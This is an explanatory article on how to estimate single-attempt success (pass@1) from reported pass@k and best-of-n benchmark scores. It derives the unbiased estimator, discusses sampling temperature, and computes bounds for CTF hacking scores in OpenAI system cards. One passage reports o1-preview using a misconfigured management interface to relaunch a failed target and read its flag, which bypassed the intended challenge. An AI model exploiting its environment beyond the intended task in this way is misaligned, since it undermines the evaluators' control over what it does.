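# Estimating one-attempt success (pass@1) from reported pass@k and best-of-n benchmark scores

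## What pass@1, pass@k and best-of-n scores measure

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it solves. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The score therefore depends on how many attempts the developer allowed and how the developer counted them. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. A best-of-n score comes from generating n answers to each task and submitting one of them. Developers publish all three kinds of score, so a reader who wants pass@1 may have to estimate it from one of the other two.

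Suppose two developers test their models on the same 100 hacking challenges. The first runs each challenge once and reports 60%. The second runs each challenge twelve times, counts it as solved if any run succeeds, and reports 75%. If all the challenges are equally hard for the second model, a success rate of about 11% per attempt would give that score. If it instead solves 75 challenges every time and never solves the other 25, its success rate per attempt is 75%. Its true rate could be anywhere in that range, so we can't tell from the reported scores which model is better at a single attempt.

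Real scoring rules differ about as much. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports pass@12 from 16 runs of each professional-level capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise in which the model must break into a system or decode something to retrieve a hidden string. Anthropic uses pass@1 on Cybench, a public set of 40 such challenges, of which it runs 35. The web summary *Cybench* lists 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6, each over 30 trials per challenge. The different challenge sets also make the two companies' scores hard to compare, but the number of attempts matters even when everything else stays the same. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% of the tasks in a reverse-engineering benchmark in one attempt and 68.7% within four.

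### Tasks, attempts and success rates

A task is one problem together with a grader that marks the result as a success or a failure. An attempt is one complete try by a model at one task; papers also call it a sample, a rollout or a trial. Attempts vary widely in size. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. An attempt at one of these is a single generated function, which succeeds if it passes the unit tests. For an agent, which takes many steps and uses tools, an attempt is the whole run. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, count the agent's actions, the states it observes and any exchanges with a user together as one sample.

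The definitions require a yes-or-no outcome, which some benchmarks have to impose. For example, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a visual reasoning test, counts an attempt as correct only if it meets every criterion in the rubric, so an answer with two of three required facts fails. An average of partial credit is not a pass@1 and can rank models differently. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) reports both average reward and the full-pass rate, which is the pass@1, for four models on simulated banking work. On the 25 tasks without follow-up instructions, Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average reward than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.513 against 0.438) but a lower full-pass rate (38.5% against 42.0%).

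The per-task success rate, p, is the probability that a single attempt solves a given task under fixed settings, including the prompt, tools, time and token budgets, and sampling temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. Changing any of these settings can change p. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% on AutomationBench in Anthropic's published table and 50.3% in Meta's, and attributed gaps of that size to differences in benchmark version, tools, budgets or scoring. Converting pass@k to pass@1 does not correct for these differences.

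A model's single-sample success rate, p, can vary from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across the tasks in one benchmark. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which their 12-billion-parameter Codex model had rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Pass@1 for a benchmark is the average of p over its tasks, which would be 35.8% for these three.

### The formula for pass@k

Take one task with success rate p, and let q = 1 - p be the chance that an attempt fails. Assume that the attempts are independent: each starts afresh, and the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all k attempts fail is then q^k, and in every other case at least one succeeds. So for one task:

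pass@k = 1 - q^k = 1 - (1 - p)^k

On a benchmark of M tasks, each task has its own q. The benchmark's pass@k, written P_k, is the average of the per-task values:

P_k = 1 - (average of q^k over the M tasks)

With k = 1 this reduces to the average of p, which is pass@1. As k grows, P_k rises or stays level, and it approaches the share of tasks on which p is above zero, however slightly. Applied to the three Codex problems, the formula gives:

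| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem with p = 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Problem with p = 0.17 | 17% | 84.5% | over 99.9% |
| Problem with p = 0.005 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| Average of the three | 35.8% | 63.1% | 79.8% |

The middle problem accounts for most of the gain from the first ten attempts, while most of the gain from the next ninety comes from the hard problem, which the model solves on average once in 200 attempts.

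The one-task formula applies to each task separately, and the averaging comes afterwards. Putting the average success rate of 35.8% straight into the formula gives a pass@10 of 98.8%, while the true figure is 63.1%. Milletarì and Kundu warn against this shortcut.

Chen and colleagues took pass@k from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues, who generated k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any program passed the tests. Chen's team drew more than k samples per problem and used an unbiased formula to get a less noisy estimate. With this formula, a developer can run 16 attempts per problem and report pass@12.

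### Best-of-n and some confusing labels

In a best-of-n score, a selector picks one of the n answers to be graded, without access to the grader. The selector might be another model or a simple rule. Chen and colleagues tested a rule on Codex-S, a version of their model with extra training on standalone functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with a single sample, and 44.5% when the rule chose, from 100 samples, the one with the model's highest average confidence per token. At least one of the 100 samples was correct on 77.5% of problems, which is the pass@100 score. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the best of k samples when the selector is an oracle that already knows the tests. Best-of-n cannot exceed pass@n for the same set of answers, because a selector cannot submit a correct answer that the model never produced. Picking at random gives pass@1 on average.

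A score's label doesn't always show which of these a developer computed. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) reports Best@3, the highest partial-credit score among three attempts at each task. It uses the grader's own marks to pick the best attempt, with no separate selector, and calls the result an "oracle-style capability ceiling". OpenAI's "combined pass rate" on its Cyber Range, a set of 11 simulated network attacks, is a pass@16, although the name suggests pass@1. OpenAI marked a scenario as passed if any of 16 trials succeeded, so the 72.7% for GPT-5.2-Codex (8 of 11 scenarios) doesn't distinguish scenarios the model solved once from those it solved every time.

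Other developers state the rule explicitly. Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash gives pass@1 scores except where noted, and says that "single attempt" settings exclude majority voting, in which the system submits the most common answer among its samples. Irregular, a security company that tests models for hacking ability, gives both kinds of score for one benchmark in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, with an average success rate of 59% and at least one success on 9 of 10 scenarios.

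Pass^k, with a caret, is easy to misread as pass@k. It is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k on a single task and falls as k rises.

### Two benchmarks with the same pass@1

A model could have a pass@1 of 50% on two benchmarks of ten tasks each. On the even benchmark, its probability p of solving a task in one attempt is 0.5 for every task. On the split benchmark, it always solves five tasks and always fails the other five.

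With four attempts on the even benchmark, the chance of failing every attempt at a task is 0.5^4, or 6.25%, so pass@4 is 93.75%. On the split benchmark, the chance q of failing a single attempt is 0 for five tasks and 1 for the rest. Raising 0 or 1 to the fourth power doesn't change it, so the average of q^4 is still one half and pass@4 is 50%.

| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
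| Even benchmark: p = 0.5 on all ten tasks | 50% | 75% | 93.75% | 99.6% |
| Split benchmark: p = 1 on five, p = 0 on five | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Extra attempts help only on tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and pass@1 doesn't show how many of those there are. Converting pass@k to pass@1 runs into the same problem. Suppose a developer reports only a pass@4 of 50%. The model could always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest, as on the split benchmark, which gives a pass@1 of 50%. Or it could have the same chance of success on every task, which gives a pass@1 of 1 - 0.5^(1/4), about 15.9%. Without evidence of how success is spread over the tasks, pass@k therefore gives only a range for pass@1, here from 15.9% to 50%.

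Real models show a milder version of the same pattern. Rupawalla ran four models eight times on each of 25 banking tasks in which a simulated colleague supplies information and revises instructions along the way. The pass@8 column below follows from the number of tasks each model never solved.

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved all 8 times | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 7 | 2 | 72% |
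| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 11 | 5 | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 6 | 1 | 76% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 3 | 0 | 88% |

Gemini and Grok have the same pass@1, with 73 full passes in 200 attempts each, but their pass@8 scores differ by 12 points. Sol has a higher pass@1 than Grok, but its pass@8 is 32 points lower because its successes are concentrated on a few tasks that it solves reliably, while Grok's are spread over nearly all the tasks. These figures are rough because there are only 25 tasks, so the 12-point gap between Gemini and Grok is a difference of three tasks. Rupawalla treats the differences between the models' full-pass rates on this half of the benchmark as inconclusive.

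A larger comparison, on about 500 business tasks, found the opposite pattern, with pass@1 changing and pass@k hardly changing. Milletarì and Kundu tested the Qwen-3.8-27b model before and after a round of reinforcement learning. Pass@1 rose in all five business areas they tested, including from 47.9% to 62.4% in banking support. At five attempts the difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant, and at twenty it had almost vanished. Milletarì and Kundu think training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. If the developer had published only pass@20, readers would not have seen the improvement in pass@1, which matters most to someone who runs the model once.

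### Pass@1 from one trial and from many

Pass@1 "over 30 trials" is an average across the trials, though it is easily mistaken for pass@30. A task solved in 3 of the 30 trials adds 0.1 to the total, whereas pass@30 would count it as solved. Averaging more trials makes the estimate of pass@1 more precise without changing the quantity being estimated. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* uses three attempts per task for nearly all of its main results and one attempt in some side experiments, and correctly calls both pass@1. *N-GRPO* (2026), a paper on a training method for reasoning models, puts the mean of 32 samples in a column headed "@1". Google averages over several trials on its smaller benchmarks, where chance affects scores the most.

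The precision gained from repeated attempts again depends on how success is spread across tasks. For a fixed benchmark of M tasks with n attempts per task, the variance of the measured pass@1 is the sum of p(1 - p) over the tasks, divided by nM². On the even benchmark above, one attempt per task gives a standard deviation of 15.8 percentage points, and about one run in three would score below 40% or above 60%. Thirty attempts per task cut the standard deviation to 2.9 points. On the split benchmark, p(1 - p) is zero for every task, so a single run gives exactly 50%.

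More attempts do not make up for a small number of tasks if the aim is to predict performance on other tasks of the same kind. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks and got a standard error of 7.3 points for the wider population of tasks. Run-to-run chance alone would have given a standard error of 2.0 points. The rest came from sampling only 20 tasks, and more attempts at those tasks would not have reduced it.

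Running every task many times also gives a developer direct evidence of how success is spread across tasks, because the successes can be counted for each one. An averaged score discards this information. In a single run of the even benchmark, a model may well solve five tasks out of ten, which looks identical to a run of the split benchmark. A second run would almost certainly distinguish the two. The model would solve the same five tasks again on the split benchmark, but on the even one it would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of repeating its exact pattern of successes and failures.

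## Codex on HumanEval: the unbiased estimator and the choice of temperature

The standard estimator of pass@k comes from OpenAI's 2021 evaluation of Codex, a family of language models with up to 12 billion parameters, further trained on Python code from GitHub. Chen and colleagues wrote the 164 HumanEval problems by hand, because GitHub already held solutions to many existing exercises, and gave each problem an average of 7.7 unit tests. They drew 200 samples per problem and reported pass@k for k up to 100. *HumanEval benchmark*, a reference page by the software company Klu, lists the benchmark as saturated for comparing the strongest models, but researchers still use the estimator. For example, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applies it to competition mathematics with k as high as 256.

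### Drawing more than k samples

Chen's team took pass@k from *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), which measured something slightly different. *SPoC* described a system that translated pseudocode into C++ and reported its "success rate at B", the share of programs it got right within B trials. Each trial was an attempt to compile one candidate program and run it on the public test cases. The system succeeded 44.7% of the time with 100 trials, against about 25% for its single most probable translation. It tried candidates in order of decreasing probability instead of drawing them at random, so the attempts had no common success rate p, and the formula 1 - q^k does not describe them. Chen's team applied the same rule to independent random samples, for which the formula holds.

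The simplest way to measure pass@k is to draw exactly k samples per problem and check whether any passes. The result is noisy because each problem scores either 0 or 1. On the Codex problem with p = 0.17, the true pass@10 is 84.5%, but the score from ten samples has a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. Drawing 200 samples and using the unbiased estimator cuts that to about 5 points, according to the exact variance Milletarì and Kundu derive. The improvement is smaller when k is closer to n. For the problem with p = 0.005 and k = 100, the standard deviation falls only from 49 points to 32, because 200 samples contain just two separate batches of 100.

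Averaging over the benchmark removes much of this noise. With one batch for each of the 164 problems, the standard deviation of the overall score is at most 3.9 points, which is still enough to reverse the order of two similar models.

### Deriving the estimator

Take one problem with n samples, of which c passed. Pick k of the n samples at random, without putting any back. There are C(n, k) possible selections, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A selection contains no success only if all k samples come from the n - c failures, which can happen in C(n - c, k) ways. The share of selections with at least one success is therefore:

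estimated pass@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k samples fail, every selection of k samples contains a success, so the estimate is 1. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all problems.

An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated experiments equals the true quantity. This one is unbiased because any k of the samples are k independent attempts, which include at least one success with probability 1 - q^k. The estimator averages over all selections of k samples, and the overlap between them doesn't affect the expected value of the average.

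Chen and colleagues prove the same thing algebraically. The probability of exactly c successes in n samples is C(n, c) p^c q^(n-c), so the expected share of selections without a success is:

sum over c of [C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, c) p^c q^(n-c)

= sum over c of C(n - k, c) p^c q^(n-c)

= q^k × sum over c of C(n - k, c) p^c q^(n-k-c)

= q^k

The first step uses the identity C(n, c) × C(n - c, k) = C(n, k) × C(n - k, c). Both sides count the ways to choose a group of c items and a separate group of k items from n. The last sum adds the probabilities of every possible number of successes in n - k attempts, so it equals 1.

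Suppose 3 of a model's 8 samples pass and we want to estimate pass@5. There are 56 ways to choose five samples from eight, and only one of them leaves out all three successes, so the estimate is 55/56, or 0.982.

With 200 samples and k = 100, the number of selections has 59 digits, and dividing numbers of that size can cause rounding errors. Cancelling the factorials gives a product that avoids them:

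estimated pass@k = 1 - (1 - k/(n - c + 1)) × (1 - k/(n - c + 2)) × ... × (1 - k/n)

There is one factor for each success. In the example the factors are 1/6, 2/7 and 3/8, and their product is again 1/56.

### Why the shortcut is too low

One shortcut is to estimate p by c/n and put it into the one-task formula, which gives 1 - (1 - c/n)^k. In the example, this is 1 - (5/8)^5, or 0.905. Chen and colleagues interpret the shortcut as drawing k samples with replacement, so the same failed sample can come up several times. *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4* (2025), a blog tutorial, explains that without replacement, each failure drawn leaves one fewer failure in the pool. After one failure in the example, the chance of another is 4/7, while the shortcut keeps it at 5/8.

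If p were exactly 3/8, 0.905 would be the right answer. But c/n is only an estimate of p, and the model could easily have passed two samples or four. The table shows the possible results for a task with p = 3/8, when n = 8 and k = 5.

| Successes in 8 samples | Chance of this count | Unbiased estimate | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 11.2% | 62.5% | 48.7% |
| 2 | 23.5% | 89.3% | 76.3% |
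| 3 | 28.2% | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| 4 | 21.1% | 100% | 96.9% |
| 5 or more | 13.7% | 100% | over 99% |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 90.5% | 82.9% |

The unbiased estimate is too high when the count is 3 and too low when it is 2, but it averages out to the true value. The shortcut averages 7.6 points too low because 1 - (1 - x)^k is a concave function of x (its graph bends downward), so one success too few lowers the result by more than one success too many raises it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of any concave function's values is at most its value at the average.

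More samples shrink the error, but slowly. Chen and colleagues found that a gap remained even when n was more than five times k. For their problem with p = 0.005, the true pass@100 is 39.4%, but the shortcut with 200 samples would average 32.6%. A developer that used the shortcut could raise its score by drawing more samples, without changing the model.

Jensen's inequality also explains why the same formula overestimates pass@k when applied to a benchmark's average success rate, as in the earlier example of the three Codex problems. The correct calculation applies the formula to each problem's success rate and then averages the results.

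### Pass@1 from the same samples

With k = 1 the estimator becomes 1 - (n - c)/n, which is c/n. A developer that has computed pass@k from more than k samples per task must have counted c for every task, so it can publish pass@1 by averaging c/n across tasks, without running more samples. OpenAI's *human-eval*, the scoring program for HumanEval, saves the result of every sample and by default prints pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100. If OpenAI used the same estimator for the pass@12 it reported from 16 runs of each hacking challenge, it also had the counts needed to calculate pass@1.

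The exception is n = k, when the estimator depends only on whether c is zero, as *What RL Brings to Reasoning* notes. A developer could then stop sampling each task at the first success and never learn how many of the k attempts would have passed.

No unbiased estimator of pass@k exists when k is larger than the number of samples, n. The expected value of any formula based on c is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while 1 - (1 - p)^k has degree k, so the two can't be equal for every p. OpenAI's program skips any such k.

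In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) prove that n attempts per task determine pass@k only up to k = n in general, even with an unlimited supply of similar tasks. They examined four sets of published results with 10,000 attempts per task. With only 16 attempts per task, the failure rate at k = 1,000 would have been uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and over 2,600 in the worst. Estimating pass@k beyond k = n requires an assumption about how success rates vary between tasks, such as the one Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues make in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*. Developers can still compute pass@1, which needs only one attempt per task.

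### How temperature changes with k

A language model assigns a raw score to every token that could come next. The software divides these scores by the sampling temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens and a high one makes the probabilities more equal. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and 67% and 33% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the model always outputs the most likely token.

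Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature depended on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. For Codex-S, which was trained further, they used 0 for pass@1 and 1 for pass@100. They explained that a higher temperature produces more varied samples, and pass@k needs only one of them to be correct.

This explanation is incomplete, because on a single task the best temperature is the same for every k. Pass@k on one task is 1 - (1 - p)^k, which rises whenever p rises, so the temperature with the highest p gives the highest pass@k, whether k is 1 or 100. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) credits this observation to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025). For independent attempts, the best temperature for a benchmark can change with k only if its tasks respond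 differently to temperature.

Suppose a benchmark has one easy task with p = 0.9 and one hard task with p = 0.005. Raising the temperature makes the model less reliable on the easy task, where p drops to 0.6, but helps it find unusual solutions to the hard one, where p rises to 0.02. Pass@1 falls from 45.3% to 31.0%, while pass@100 rises from 69.7% to 93.4%. Pass@100 rises because a hundred attempts will almost certainly solve the easy task at either temperature, while the higher p makes success on the hard task more likely.

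Jeong works out a similar case exactly. Half the tasks are easy, with success rate p = 0.60 - 0.30t at temperature t, and half are hard, with p = 0.25 + 0.15t, for temperatures between 0 and 1. The best temperature is 0 for one or two attempts, 0.32 for three, 0.54 for five and 0.67 for ten. Jeong also gives a counterexample in which the best temperature falls from 1 for a single attempt towards 0.42 as k grows. Most tasks in the counterexample are hard and gain a lot from a higher temperature, so the highest setting is already best at k = 1. Jeong proves that the best temperature cannot fall as k grows if two conditions hold. Raising the temperature must always help harder tasks more, or hurt them less, relative to their current success rates, and pass@k must have a single peak as temperature varies. The paper contains no experiments on models.

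*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured how temperature affects success on individual questions. It tested four models on coding, mathematics and social reasoning, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly every question, the model either always succeeded at temperature 0 and did worse as the temperature rose, or always failed at 0, improved up to some best temperature and then declined. The paper also shows that the choice of temperature matters most on questions that take the model roughly k attempts to solve, since within k attempts it nearly always solves much easier questions and nearly always fails much harder ones. A planned mix of temperatures beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but most of that advantage disappeared when the best single temperature was chosen for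 each k.

### Temperature in reasoning models

Recent results on reasoning models suggest that temperature often has little effect on pass@1 within the usual range. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, tested Qwen3 models at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, with 1,024 samples per question at each temperature above 0. For the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature on all five benchmarks, but pass@1,024 differed. At temperature 0.6, the model solved 60.0% of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, at least once. Across all the temperatures tested, it solved 73.3% at least once.

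The second figure comes from about twelve times as many samples, but Wu and colleagues also drew 13,312 samples at a single temperature and found no further valid solutions. Their evidence that certain problems need certain temperatures is weaker. In their case study, the model solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 samples at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. Even if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, about one in seven runs of 1,024 samples would contain no success.

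Other studies find moderate effects. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports pass@256 of 58.3% at temperature 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8 for a Qwen3-4B model after reinforcement learning. With only 120 problems, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a base model did worse above temperature 1.0, while a version trained with reinforcement learning stayed fairly stable. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) reports that the best temperature tends to be higher for models whose training data more closely matches the task.

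### Converting scores measured at different temperatures

Write P_k(t) for a benchmark's pass@k at temperature t. At any one temperature, pass@1 must lie in this range:

1 - (1 - P_k(t))^(1/k) ≤ P_1(t) ≤ P_k(t)

Pass@1 is at the lower limit for the even benchmark described earlier and at the upper limit for the split benchmark. Both limits are for pass@1 at the temperature that produced the pass@k score. Many researchers use the same temperature for every k, in which case the range applies directly to the pass@1 from the same experiment. The two reinforcement-learning studies use 0.6 for their main results, and Chen and colleagues used 0.6 for every k on APPS, a larger programming benchmark, while noting that a lower temperature could have improved pass@1.

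If a developer instead picks the best temperature for each score, the range still holds. Let t_1 be the best temperature for pass@1 and t_k the best for pass@k, chosen from the same set of candidates. Then:

Upper limit: P_1(t_1) ≤ P_k(t_1) ≤ P_k(t_k)

Lower limit: P_1(t_1) ≥ P_1(t_k) ≥ 1 - (1 - P_k(t_k))^(1/k)

Each line uses the range at one temperature and the fact that t_1 maximizes pass@1 or that t_k maximizes pass@k. Jeong's example with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks shows how this reasoning works and where it fails.

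| Temperature | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5% | 97.2% |
| 0.67 | 37.5% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 35.0% | 98.3% |

The best pass@10 is 99.0%, which implies a pass@1 between 37.1% and 99.0%. The pass@1 at the same temperature (37.5%) and the best pass@1 (42.5%) are both in this range, but the pass@1 at temperature 1 (35.0%) is below it. Only the upper limit is reliable when a developer tunes the temperature for pass@k and a user runs the model at another setting, whereas only the lower limit is reliable when pass@k comes from an arbitrary temperature and pass@1 from its best one.

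A range computed from sampled attempts does not apply to a single deterministic answer at temperature 0. Suppose the model's answer to every task depends on one token, and it picks the right token 40% of the time and one particular wrong token 60%. Pass@2 is 64%, which implies a pass@1 between 40% and 64%, yet at temperature 0 the model fails every task. If the percentages are swapped, pass@2 is 84% and the model solves every task at temperature 0. The proof for best temperatures also covers temperature 0 if the developer included it among the candidates for both scores. In Jeong's example temperature 0 behaves like any other setting, but in a real model it makes every p either 0 or 1, apart from stray randomness in the computation.

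Three recent papers compare the two kinds of score. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to about two bits per weight, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested the base version of Qwen3-4B.

| Model and test | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 60.6% | 65.0% |
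| Llama 3.1 8B, 60 MATH problems | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-4B base, 30 problems from AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-4B base, 90 problems from AIME 2022–2024 | 11.1% | 10.0% |

The compressed model did worse at temperature 0 partly because it got stuck repeating itself more often, in 28.8% of its answers compared with 18.0% at temperature 0.6. The other differences favour temperature 0 but involve only a few problems, four out of 60 for Llama and about one out of 30 on AIME 2025.

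## Hacking tests scored over 10, 12 or 30 attempts: bounds from a single k

Security specialists compete in capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs, and AI developers reuse them to measure how well a model can hack. OpenAI gives the model a Linux computer with hacking tools installed. In a single attempt, the model can run commands, read the results and correct many mistakes before it finds the hidden string, called the flag, or reaches a limit on tool use.

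A model gets full credit for finding the flag, whatever method it uses. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024, most of the solutions o1-preview and o1-mini found were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. In one case, the target system failed to start, and o1-preview found a misconfigured management interface, launched a new copy of the target and read the flag from its logs. When a model has 12 attempts at each challenge, a shortcut that works once gets the same credit as a method that works every time.

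OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, with 10 attempts at each challenge, solved 19% of those at high-school level, 0% at college level and 1% at professional level. In the December system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) allowed 12 attempts and reported 46%, 13% and 13% at the same levels. The high-school scores are therefore a pass@10 of 19% for GPT-4o and a pass@12 of 46% for o1.

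### The range for pass@1

If the attempts at each task are independent and each fails with probability q, the chance that all k fail is r = q^k, so q = r^(1/k). The average of r over the benchmark is 1 - P_k, where P_k is the benchmark's pass@k, and pass@1 is one minus the average of q.

For k above 1, r^(1/k) is a concave function of r. By Jensen's inequality, its average over the tasks is at most its value at the average r:

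average of q ≤ (1 - P_k)^(1/k)

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives a lower limit for pass@1. The upper limit holds because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power never makes it larger. Since q^k ≤ q on every task, the average of q is at least 1 - P_k. Together they give the range that the discussion of temperature used:

1 - (1 - P_k)^(1/k) ≤ pass@1 ≤ P_k

Pass@1 equals the lower limit only when all tasks are equally hard, as on the even benchmark, and the upper limit only when the model either always or never solves each task, as on the split benchmark. Both limits are sharp, which means that nobody can narrow the range without more information than P_k. (Reaching the upper limit exactly also requires P_k times the number of tasks to be a whole number.)

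For o1 on the high-school challenges, 0.54^(1/12) is 0.950, so pass@1 is between 5.0% and 46%. The table shows four ways to get the same pass@12.

| Success rates across the challenges | pass@12 | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 5.0% on every challenge | 46% | 5.0% |
| p = 19.0% on half, zero on the rest | 46% | 9.5% |
| Always solved on 20%, p = 3.2% on the rest | 46% | 22.6% |
| Always solved on 46%, zero on the rest | 46% | 46% |

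The pass@1 in the second row is close to the bottom of the range even though the model cannot solve half the challenges. A model with a 19% success rate on a challenge solves it within 12 attempts 92% of the time, so pass@12 hardly distinguishes a 19% success rate from a 100% one. Pass@1 is near the top of the range only if the model reliably solves most of the challenges it can solve at all.

A simpler lower limit on pass@1 is P_k/k. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is kp. Averaging over the tasks gives P_k ≤ k × pass@1. This argument doesn't assume independence, so the limit holds even if the attempts affect one another. However, it is a weaker limit, especially for high scores.

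| Reported pass@12 | P_k/k | Sharp lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 13% |
| 27% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 27% |
| 46% | 3.8% | 5.0% | 46% |
| 76% | 6.3% | 11.2% | 76% |
| 95% | 7.9% | 22.1% | 95% |

The two lower limits are nearly equal when the score is 13%, because equally hard tasks with a score that low would rarely have more than one success in 12 attempts. When the score is 95%, repeated successes are common, and P_k/k does not account for them. With 12 attempts, P_k/k is at most 8.3%, even for a perfect score.

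More attempts make the range wider. GPT-4o's card also gives a pass@100 of 95% on OpenAI's coding interview for research engineers. That score is compatible with any pass@1 from 3.0% to 95%.

### Converting to a nearby number of attempts

A pass@12 score says little about pass@1 but a lot about pass@10. For any number of attempts j below k, the same proof works with q^j, which equals r^(j/k), in place of q:

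1 - (1 - P_k)^(j/k) ≤ P_j ≤ P_k

If j is larger than k, r^(j/k) bends upward instead of downward, and the formula becomes an upper limit:

P_k ≤ P_j ≤ 1 - (1 - P_k)^(j/k)

These formulas put GPT-4o and o1 on the same number of attempts. All figures are for the high-school challenges.

| Attempts | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% to 19% | 5.0% to 46% |
| 4 | 8.1% to 19% | 18.6% to 46% |
| 5 | 10.0% to 19% | 22.6% to 46% |
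| 10 | 19% (reported) | 40.2% to 46% |
| 12 | 19% to 22.3% | 46% (reported) |

With 10 attempts, o1's score would be at least 40.2%, more than twice GPT-4o's 19%. The two extra attempts therefore account for at most 5.8 points of the 27-point gap between the reported scores. o1 scores higher at any number of attempts from five to twelve. With four or fewer, the models' possible scores overlap, so we can't tell from the reported scores which is better. GPT-4o could have a pass@1 of 19% if it solved the same few challenges every time, while o1 could have a pass@1 of 5.0% if it had the same small chance of solving each one.

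### Differences between the two tests

Scores converted to the same k can still come from different tests. OpenAI tested GPT-4o on 172 challenges in four categories (attacking web applications, attacking programs over a network, analysing compiled programs and breaking cryptography), with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. For o1, it described the set as "over a hundred" challenges, added a fifth category for miscellaneous problems and allowed 60 rounds. The sets don't appear to match, and the higher limit on tool use could raise p by itself.

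OpenAI's repeated tests of o1-preview show how much such changes can matter. It published three sets of pass@12 scores for the model in 2024.

| o1-preview | High school | College | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| September card, near-final version | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| September card, final version | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| December card, updated method | 50% | 25% | 16% |

The first increase came from further work on the model. OpenAI attributed the differences between the September and December scores to an updated evaluation method and called them slight, although the college-level score rose from 0% to 25%. The high-school score rose by 7 points, more than the 5.8 points that two extra attempts could add to o1's score.

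So the different number of attempts can't explain why o1 scored so much higher than GPT-4o, but differences in the challenges or the tool limit may explain part of it. The September card has a cleaner comparison, a chart of pass@12 for GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1-mini.

The high-school scores also matter less for safety than the others. OpenAI required college-level and professional challenges to involve at least two linked steps of exploitation and to have no textbook solution to copy. It waived these requirements for high-school challenges and left those challenges out of its risk evaluations. By August 2025, OpenAI had stopped reporting high-school results because the challenges were too easy, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

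On the professional challenges, o1's pass@12 of 13% implies a pass@1 between 1.2% and 13%. This range spans fewer percentage points than the one for high-school challenges, but its upper limit is still about 11 times its lower limit.

### From 27% to 76% in three months

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that CTF performance improved from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It gives no number of attempts beside these figures, but in both OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the CTF score is a pass@12 from 16 runs ("rollouts") of each challenge.

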